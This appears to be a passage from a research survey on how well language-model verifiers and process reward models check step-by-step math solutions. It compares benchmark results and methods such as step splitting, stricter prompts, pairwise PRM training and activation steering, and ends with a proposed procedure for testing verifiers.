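Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps with access to the official solutions. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. A step had to be correct and properly justified, and it failed if it relied on an earlier mistake. Only the original mistake would fail under the definition of step checking that assumes the preceding steps are correct. The annotators marked 780 steps as wrong. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

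Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. For the first three columns below, the verifier judged every step. For the last, it had to name the first wrong one:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Flawed solutions rejected | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 94% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 91% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 62% | 80% | 49% |
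| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 37% | 56% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 16% | 1% |

The weak verifiers failed by accepting nearly every step. Process reward models (PRMs) also did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at locating the first error on *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 here.

Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, and found that it often accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as an identity. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch of a case analysis. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. These gaps resemble the missing steps in VAIR, but they arose naturally, and experts agreed that they mattered.

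GPT-OSS-20B judged steps much better when it reasoned at length, but taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts barely changed its score.

These verifiers date from 2025 or earlier. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has newer results on the same benchmark, using GPT-5.4 mini. Its method, which checks each proof in parts, found all the labelled errors in about as many proofs as the baseline did, so it didn't remove the difficulty.

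### Verifying steps and producing them

Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers check their own solutions. For nearly every problem, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the solver it checks.

The comparison favours verification, however. Let s be the share of steps the solver got right, A the share of correct steps the verifier accepts, and R the share of wrong steps it rejects. The share of steps judged correctly is then

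sA + (1 − s)R.

A verifier that accepts everything has A = 1 and R = 0, so it scores s, the same as the solver. To beat that score, a verifier needs to catch only a few errors without raising many false alarms. GPT-4.1 missed 86 percent of the wrong steps, but with its rates and the overall s of 58 percent, it would judge 63 percent of steps correctly.

This also explains why the finding doesn't contradict VAIR, where models solved at least 94.7 percent of the problems but often accepted flawed solutions. Every solution in VAIR's main set is flawed, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero on it. The problems are also easy to solve, so verification accuracy can't be much higher than solving accuracy.

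GPT-5 rejected 94 percent of the flawed solutions in *Hard2Verify* and 52 percent of those in VAIR, but differences between the benchmarks may explain some of the gap. A flawed solution in *Hard2Verify* has about five wrong steps on average, and flagging any step is enough to reject it. The prompt also requires a verdict on every step, which may encourage fault-finding, as in *C2-Faith*. GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 42 fully correct solutions. *Hard2Verify* also counts miscalculations and misapplied theorems as errors, which VAIR does not.

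### Incomplete proofs with a promising strategy

A proof can omit a crucial step and still look convincing if its overall approach is sound. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* when they checked the filter for their benchmark of proof quality. The problems have final answers, but the solver must also write a full proof. The filter, GPT-OSS-120B, first compares the answer with the known one, then checks that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

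They compared this filter with GPT-5.4's verdicts on 200 random solutions and examined the 17 disagreements by hand. GPT-5.4 was right in 13 of them. In 10 of those 13, the filter had accepted a solution that lacked an important step, and most of these solutions used a technique that could plausibly have led to a correct proof. The filter seems to have given credit for an argument the solver never completed.

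The other three mistakes were false rejections. In two, the verifier rejected a solution that reused a pattern of reasoning by analogy because it didn't spell out the analogy. The third involved a confusingly reworded geometry problem.

The filter's estimated accuracy is therefore 93.5 percent, but this figure includes solutions that the filter could reject by their answers alone. Checking only the answer gave the same verdict as GPT-5.4 on 73 percent of solutions. Most of the remaining 54 solutions must have had right answers but proofs that GPT-5.4 rejected. The published counts imply that the completeness check caught between 73 and 81 percent of such proofs. The true rate may be lower, because Petrov and colleagues didn't examine solutions on which the two models agreed, and both could have missed the same gap.

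Other graders have given credit for the outline of an argument even when its foundation was wrong. In an example from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a proof sets up a graph incorrectly, which makes its later use of Hall's theorem, a result about matching, meaningless. An ordinary model grader still awards points for each item in the rubric, even though the first mistake undermines the rest. Its repeated grades are so similar that a majority vote can't correct them.

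*QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a problem that asked for a symmetrical Venn diagram made from identical convex polygons, which the study says is impossible for six or more sets. One solver claimed to construct it with a vague argument about small perturbations, and some model judges gave the argument 0.9 out of 1 for its supposed rigour. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview recognised that the construction was impossible but still awarded half marks for the setup.

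### Solving ability and verdicts

Models that are better at solving problems tend to be better verifiers. Zhou and colleagues found a strong overall correlation between the two abilities across 15 models, but the relationship varied with problem difficulty. Verification accuracy rose steadily with solving ability on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at around 65 percent on hard ones, where guessing would give 50 percent.

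One would expect this if verifiers solve the problem and compare answers, and Zhou and colleagues found more direct signs that they do. Verifiers often wrote their own reference solutions. On the hard problems, 39.1 percent of the critiques that rejected a right answer contained a mistake in such a solution. These mistakes may well have caused many of the rejections, though some may not have decided the verdict.

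Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) also found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that verifier accuracy tended to rise with solving ability. However, stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Across pairs of different models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions to the same problems resembled the solver's. This may happen because the verifier solves the problem itself and makes the same mistakes as the solver, or because it trusts familiar reasoning, just as a verifier may reject valid algebra that looks strange.

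A correlation between verifying and solving ability doesn't prove that a verifier solves the problem independently, because checking steps also takes mathematical skill. For example, a verifier must know a theorem's conditions to notice that the theorem doesn't apply. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), the hard cases were flawed proofs that presented false mathematics, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking form. Pandit and colleagues also noticed that the better verifiers on *Hard2Verify* were roughly the better solvers. Answer matching is an unlikely explanation there, because most of its problems have no final answer to compare.

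Being able to solve a problem is also not enough to judge unusual solutions to it reliably. Reasoning models that can judge ordinary solutions to linear equations almost perfectly can presumably solve such equations, yet they rejected most of the valid solutions that included a detour.

Flawed solutions with right answers could show whether a verifier compares answers or checks steps. As a verifier gets better at solving the problems, it should accept more of these solutions if it compares answers, because it will more often reach the same answer. If it checks steps, it should accept fewer, because it will catch more of the errors. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues could test this, because both counted every solution with a right answer as correct.

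## Methods that make verifiers check the steps

Researchers have tried to get verifiers to check steps by changing their inputs, instructions, training or hidden states. Most of these methods make a verifier reject more flawed solutions. That alone is weak evidence that it checks the steps, because a verifier would also reject more flawed solutions if it simply rejected more solutions overall, correct or flawed.

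Random rejection is a useful baseline for these methods. If a verifier randomly rejects a fixed share of the solutions it would have accepted, its acceptance rates for sound and flawed solutions fall by the same proportion. A method that finds errors has to lower the acceptance rate for flawed solutions by a clearly larger proportion than the rate for sound ones.

### Changing what the verifier sees

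Guo and colleagues, who built MathOlympiadEval, also designed ParaStepVerifier, which judges each step in a separate model call. A program first splits the solution into steps. For each step, a model receives the problem, the rest of the solution and the step, and decides whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The model also gets a list of error types to look for, such as guessing, circular reasoning and mistakes with inequalities. ParaStepVerifier rejects the solution if any step fails.

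They tested the splitting and the error list separately. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected solutions that were flawed) and recall (the share of flawed solutions that the verifier rejected).

| Model | Whole solution | Single steps | Whole solution, error list | Single steps, error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9% | 57.6% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| o1-mini | 60.8% | 68.6% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
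| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 71.6% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

The error list alone helped more than the splitting alone for every model except o1-mini. So a good part of the improvement comes from telling the verifier what to look for.

F1 says little about sound solutions. If f solutions are flawed and the verifier rejects r solutions, c of them flawed, then

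F1 = 2c / (f + r).

In the OpenMathReasoning part of the dataset, 26 of the 56 solutions are flawed, so rejecting all 56 would score 63.4 percent. With QwQ-32B, the full method scored only 58.8 percent there. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one pair of counts fits each published score on these problems, which makes it possible to recover the false rejections:

| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flawed solutions rejected (of 26) | Sound solutions rejected (of 30) |
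|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 16 | 9 |
| Single steps | 16 | 11 |
| Whole solution, error list | 22 | 12 |
| Single steps, error list | 22 | 10 |

With the error list, the verifier rejected six more flawed solutions, but also three more sound ones. Adding the splitting let it accept two more sound solutions but did not help it catch more flawed ones. Together, the two changes reduced the number of accepted flawed solutions from 10 to 4, and the number of accepted sound ones only from 21 to 20. This is far better than random rejection, though the numbers are small.

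This is also a fair test of whether a verifier rejects flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, since 22 of the 26 flawed solutions have right answers. The plain judge rejected at most 16 of these 22, and the full method rejected at least 18.

The verifier still rejected a third of the sound solutions. A verifier that needs every step to pass is prone to this, because each step adds another chance of a false alarm. The extra calls also raised the cost of the evaluation from $0.37 to $0.97.

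ParaStepVerifier shows the model the steps after the one being checked, and these normally contain the final answer. Guo and colleagues include them so that the model can see where the solution is going, but it could then accept a doubtful step because it leads to the right answer. Their comparisons vary the splitting and the error list but not the later steps, so the effect of showing them is unknown.

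In one of their tests, Mittal and Arike cut the solution off at the step under review, which hides the answer until near the end. Deleting only the last line usually leaves the answer visible. Suppose a solution to the rectangle problem ends "The width is 15 − 9 = 6. The area is 9 × 6 = 54. Answer: 54." Without the last line, the 54 still appears in the sentence about the area. Deleting that sentence too would leave less reasoning to check, and the verifier could still compare the width with the one in its own solution.

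*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how seeing an answer affects a verifier, but in a different setting. Its models answer questions about medical images and then verify the answers. The answers are short and include no reasoning steps, so the study can't include solutions that reach correct answers through flawed reasoning.

Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks each answer the verifier has accepted. The model answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a narrower question about the image, such as where a finding is. A fresh run of the model looks at the image and answers only that question. Finally, the model decides which of the two answers this observation supports, without being told which one was proposed.

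In one ablation, the run that inspects the image was also given the two competing answers. False acceptance rose from 52.8 to 55.8 percent, an increase of 3.0 points (95 percent interval 0.6 to 5.6). The effect is small, and we can infer little from it about how much hiding an answer would help in mathematics, where the evidence is the chain itself rather than a separate image.

The full method had a larger effect, but it also made the verifier reject more right answers. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, it lowered the acceptance of wrong answers from 72.5 to 40.3 percent and that of right answers from 85.2 to 68.6 percent. Jin and colleagues compared this with random rejection, supposedly of equally many answers. But their random control lowered both rates by only about a tenth, while MirageCheck lowered them by 44 and 19 percent, so the control must have rejected too few. A fairer comparison still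 favours MirageCheck. To lower false acceptance to 40.3 percent at random, the verifier would have to discard 44 percent of its acceptances, and would then accept only 47 percent of right answers, compared with 68.6 percent under MirageCheck.

Deliberately hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again independently did much worse. It raised false acceptance on all five datasets, in one case from 68 to 95 percent. Hiding the answer stops the model from copying it, but when the model's first answer was wrong, its second was the same or compatible with it 79 percent of the time.

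### Changing the instructions

A more direct approach is to forbid the verifier from solving the problem. In the baseline prompt for *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tell the model to inspect the solution step by step, to derive something itself only when a single local derivation is needed, and not to write a new solution when the given one is wrong or incomplete. They didn't test the prompt without the ban on solving, so the ban's effect is unknown.

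Other results give little reason to expect that changing the prompt wording alone will help much. The judge for CoT-Pass@K had instructions to list errors even when the final answer was correct, but it still accepted nearly all the solutions with an injected error. Some of those errors may have been harmless.

Asking a verifier to be more critical can also make it reject more sound solutions. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a basic prompt with a stricter one on *Hard2Verify*. With the stricter prompt, Qwen3-8B located the first error in 18.0 percent of flawed solutions, up from 12.8 percent, but accepted only 78.6 percent of sound ones, down from 94.0 percent. There were 158 flawed and 42 sound solutions, so it found about eight more errors and rejected six or seven more sound solutions. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised acceptance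 of sound solutions to 92.1 percent but barely improved error detection.

Strict prompts don't always make verifiers accept fewer sound solutions. On the MATH part of *ProcessBench*, a different strict prompt raised Qwen3-8B's rate of locating errors from 58.4 to 66.8 percent and its rate of accepting sound solutions from 83.0 to 85.0 percent. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the same prompt raised the first rate by 3.5 points but lowered the second by 26. The strict prompts also transferred poorly from one benchmark to the other.

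Zhang, Fu and colleagues use two agents to check a solution. The forward agent starts from the problem and checks whether each step is enough to justify the next. The backward agent starts from the conclusion and determines what must be true for it to hold. Each agent plans its checks, carries them out one at a time with up to three runs of Python code, and then gives a verdict.

The backward check could catch a solution that ignores one of the problem's conditions. It may be less useful when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, because a right answer satisfies all the conditions. The model is asked whether the conclusion can be rigorously justified, but it could just substitute the answer back into the problem.

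For best-of-N selection, the system averages the two agents' confidence. When a solver uses the feedback to revise its work, the system accepts a solution only if both agents accept it. This rule lets fewer flawed solutions through but rejects more sound ones. For example, if each agent accepts 40 percent of flawed solutions and rejects 10 percent of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent, the pair accepts 16 percent of flawed solutions and rejects 19 percent of sound ones.

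The main results count correct final answers, so they don't show the actual rates. With 128 samples per problem, the trained 4-billion-parameter verifier chose a correct answer on 79.0 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 72.4 percent for its base model. On AIME 2024, it chose a correct answer on 16 of 30 problems, compared with 11 for the base model. Most of the gain on MATH-500 remained without Python (77.4 percent). The two agents used about three times as many tokens as the base model.

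The system may learn to accept flawed derivations, even though it is instructed to check the steps. During reinforcement learning, a verdict receives +1 if it matches the solution's label and −1 if it doesn't. The labels appear to come from the final answer. If so, the verifier would receive +1 for accepting a solution with flawed steps but a correct final answer, and −1 for rightly rejecting it.

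### Changing the training

False acceptances can also come from an imbalance in the training data that has nothing to do with final answers. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, point out that 73.1 percent of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2 percent of the solutions are correct throughout. A PRM that learns to score each step separately is therefore trained mostly on correct steps, which they argue leads it to give plausible wrong steps too much credit. Since people labelled the steps in PRM800K, this explanation doesn't depend on Monte Carlo labels.

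Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect. If the model gives them scores r₊ and r₋, the loss is

L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋),

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is large when the wrong step scores about as high as the right one or higher. To get more pairs, PRISM takes a later step of the same solution and treats it as a wrong continuation at the current point. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for instance, the final root may be correct but is out of place before the simplification that leads to it. This raises the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000. Training moves from easy pairs to hard ones.

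Agrawal and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the better PRMs on *ProcessBench*, and tested it on PRMBench, a benchmark of individual steps:

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None (original PRM) | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Steps scored separately, with added examples | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairs, without added examples | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

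PRISM accepted about a third fewer wrong steps than the original PRM but rejected three times as many correct ones. This is better than rejecting steps at random, since acceptance of correct steps fell by only 9 percent. But a verifier that can partly tell correct steps from wrong ones can achieve this just by raising its threshold. Both models score about 1.2 on d′, a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, which would mean that PRISM is stricter but no better at telling the steps apart. Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM has a better trade-off across thresholds, which a calculation from a single threshold can't rule out. They also acknowledge that fewer false acceptances can come with more false rejections.

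The second row of the table may not fit their explanation. If the training examples there contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, as matched pairs would, balancing the data did little by itself. The comparison within each pair, together with the added examples, seems to have mattered more.

They argue that false acceptances deserve priority anyway. Suppose best-of-N selection picks at random among the solutions a verifier accepts. If a share p of all solutions is sound, and the verifier accepts every sound solution and a share α of the flawed ones, the chance of picking a sound solution approaches

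p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows. For p = 0.5, this limit is 59 percent with α = 0.69 and 68 percent with α = 0.47. False rejections alone impose no such limit, because another sound solution will usually turn up. That reasoning works for selection, but someone grading a single solution gets no second draw.

PRISM's added examples should train a PRM to penalize steps that come too early. This should help it catch missing steps, since leaving out a step makes the next one come too early. VAIR's items with missing steps would be a natural test. The same training could also make the PRM reject a valid solution that combines two simple steps in one line. The PRMBench figures don't separate solutions by whether the final answer is right, so they can't show whether PRISM helps specifically with flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

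Mang and colleagues propose rubric rewards as a cure for Miracle Steps, and these rewards target such solutions more directly. With a step-wise rubric, the verifier gives marks for the parts of a derivation instead of a single verdict. For the rectangle, it might give one mark for halving the perimeter, one for subtracting the length and one for multiplying. A solution that reaches 54 without a valid width would lose marks despite its right answer, so training would favour it less than a sound one.

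Rubrics can lead graders to reject correct solutions. For example, a rigid rubric that requires halving the perimeter would penalize a solution that solves 18 + 2w = 30 instead. Graders can also accept flawed solutions if they mark each rubric item separately, as happened with the olympiad proof built on an incorrect graph.

### Changing the hidden states

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues noticed that when verifiers write a paragraph about a step, they often seem to be justifying a verdict they have already reached. In one example, a solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. Qwen3-8B repeated the working and accepted it, although the correct result is x + 59. The researchers suspected that the hidden state at the paragraph break just before such a passage is already biased toward accepting or rejecting the step.

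To test this, they had the verifier judge the same flawed solutions 16 times each and kept those on which it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything. They averaged the hidden states at the paragraph break before the flawed step, separately for the two outcomes, and took the difference:

d = (average before a correct rejection) − (average before a false acceptance).

Adding a multiple of d to the hidden state at each paragraph break makes the verifier stricter. A second vector, built in the same way from sound solutions, makes it more lenient. After steering, Qwen3-8B recalculated the expression and found x + 59. With the strict vector at its best setting, the model passed a third fewer flawed solutions to MATH problems as fully correct. The lenient vector cut rejections of sound solutions by 56.5 percent.

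Applying either vector to every solution improves one rate but worsens the other. The full method, VerifySteer, therefore uses a small classifier that reads the hidden states and estimates whether the solution is correct. VerifySteer steers the verifier toward strictness if the solution looks wrong and toward leniency if it looks right. It does not steer at paragraph breaks where the hidden state already points in the intended direction. The table compares VerifySteer with the same prompt without steering. FARE-20B is a version of GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned for evaluation.

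| Verifier | Test set | First error located | Sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 18.0% → 21.5% | 58.4% → 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 66.8% → 68.7% | 85.0% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Omni-MATH | 58.6% → 61.8% | 75.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | *Hard2Verify* | 18.0% → 21.5% | 78.6% → 76.2% |
| FARE-20B | *Hard2Verify* | 28.5% → 37.3% | 76.2% → 81.0% |

Both rates improve in four of the five rows, so the gains in error detection aren't just a result of rejecting more often. Most of the gains are modest, and on *Hard2Verify* even the steered verifiers miss the first error in well over half of the flawed solutions.

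These results pool flawed solutions that have right answers with those that have wrong answers. About a third of the flawed solutions in the Omni-MATH part of *ProcessBench* have right answers, but the gain there could come entirely from those with wrong answers. If most flawed solutions in the classifier's training data also had wrong answers, the classifier may have learned to recognise right answers instead of sound reasoning. VerifySteer would then make the verifier more lenient on flawed solutions with right answers, where it most needs to be strict. Comparing the classifier's estimates for these solutions with its estimates for sound ones would show whether this happens.

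### A procedure for testing a verifier

The five solutions to 16/64 suggest a test that can tell these possibilities apart. It requires problems with a single checkable answer and several versions of each solution:

| Version | How to make it | Should the verifier accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Sound | Use a solution that experts have approved | yes |
| (b) Flawed, right answer | Plant an error that later steps rely on, then a second that restores the right answer | no |
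| (c) Wrong last line | Change only the final answer of (a) | no |
| (d) Flawed, wrong answer | Plant the first error from (b) and carry it through to the end | no |
| (e) Answer hidden | Cut (a) and (b) off before the answer appears or becomes obvious, but after the first error in (b) | only the sound one |

The test then has five steps:

1. Collect sound solutions from several models, including some that take an unusual route. Solutions from the verifier's own model shouldn't dominate, because all six models that Jin and colleagues tested were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.
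2. Have the verifier solve each problem in a separate run. Without this, a rejection of (c) could come from either its own answer or the mismatch with the chain.
3. Make the versions and have people confirm that the planted errors matter. Keep deleted and reordered steps in a separate group, since experts disagree about whether these are errors.
4. Run the verifier on all versions with the same prompt and token limit. Ask it to name the first faulty step, and count unfinished verdicts separately. For (e), tell it that the solution is incomplete.
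5. Report the share accepted for each version, with the unusual solutions in (a) listed separately.

With 200 solutions per version, an acceptance rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Testing a countermeasure requires measuring two rates with and without it: how often the verifier accepts sound solutions, and how often it accepts flawed solutions with right answers. Suppose these rates are 95 and 60 percent, and a new prompt lowers them to 76 and 48 percent. The verifier now accepts fewer flawed solutions, but both rates have fallen by a fifth, as they would have if it had randomly rejected a fifth of the solutions it used to accept. If the prompt had lowered the rates to 90 and 30 percent, the verifier would have become better at telling sound solutions from flawed ones.
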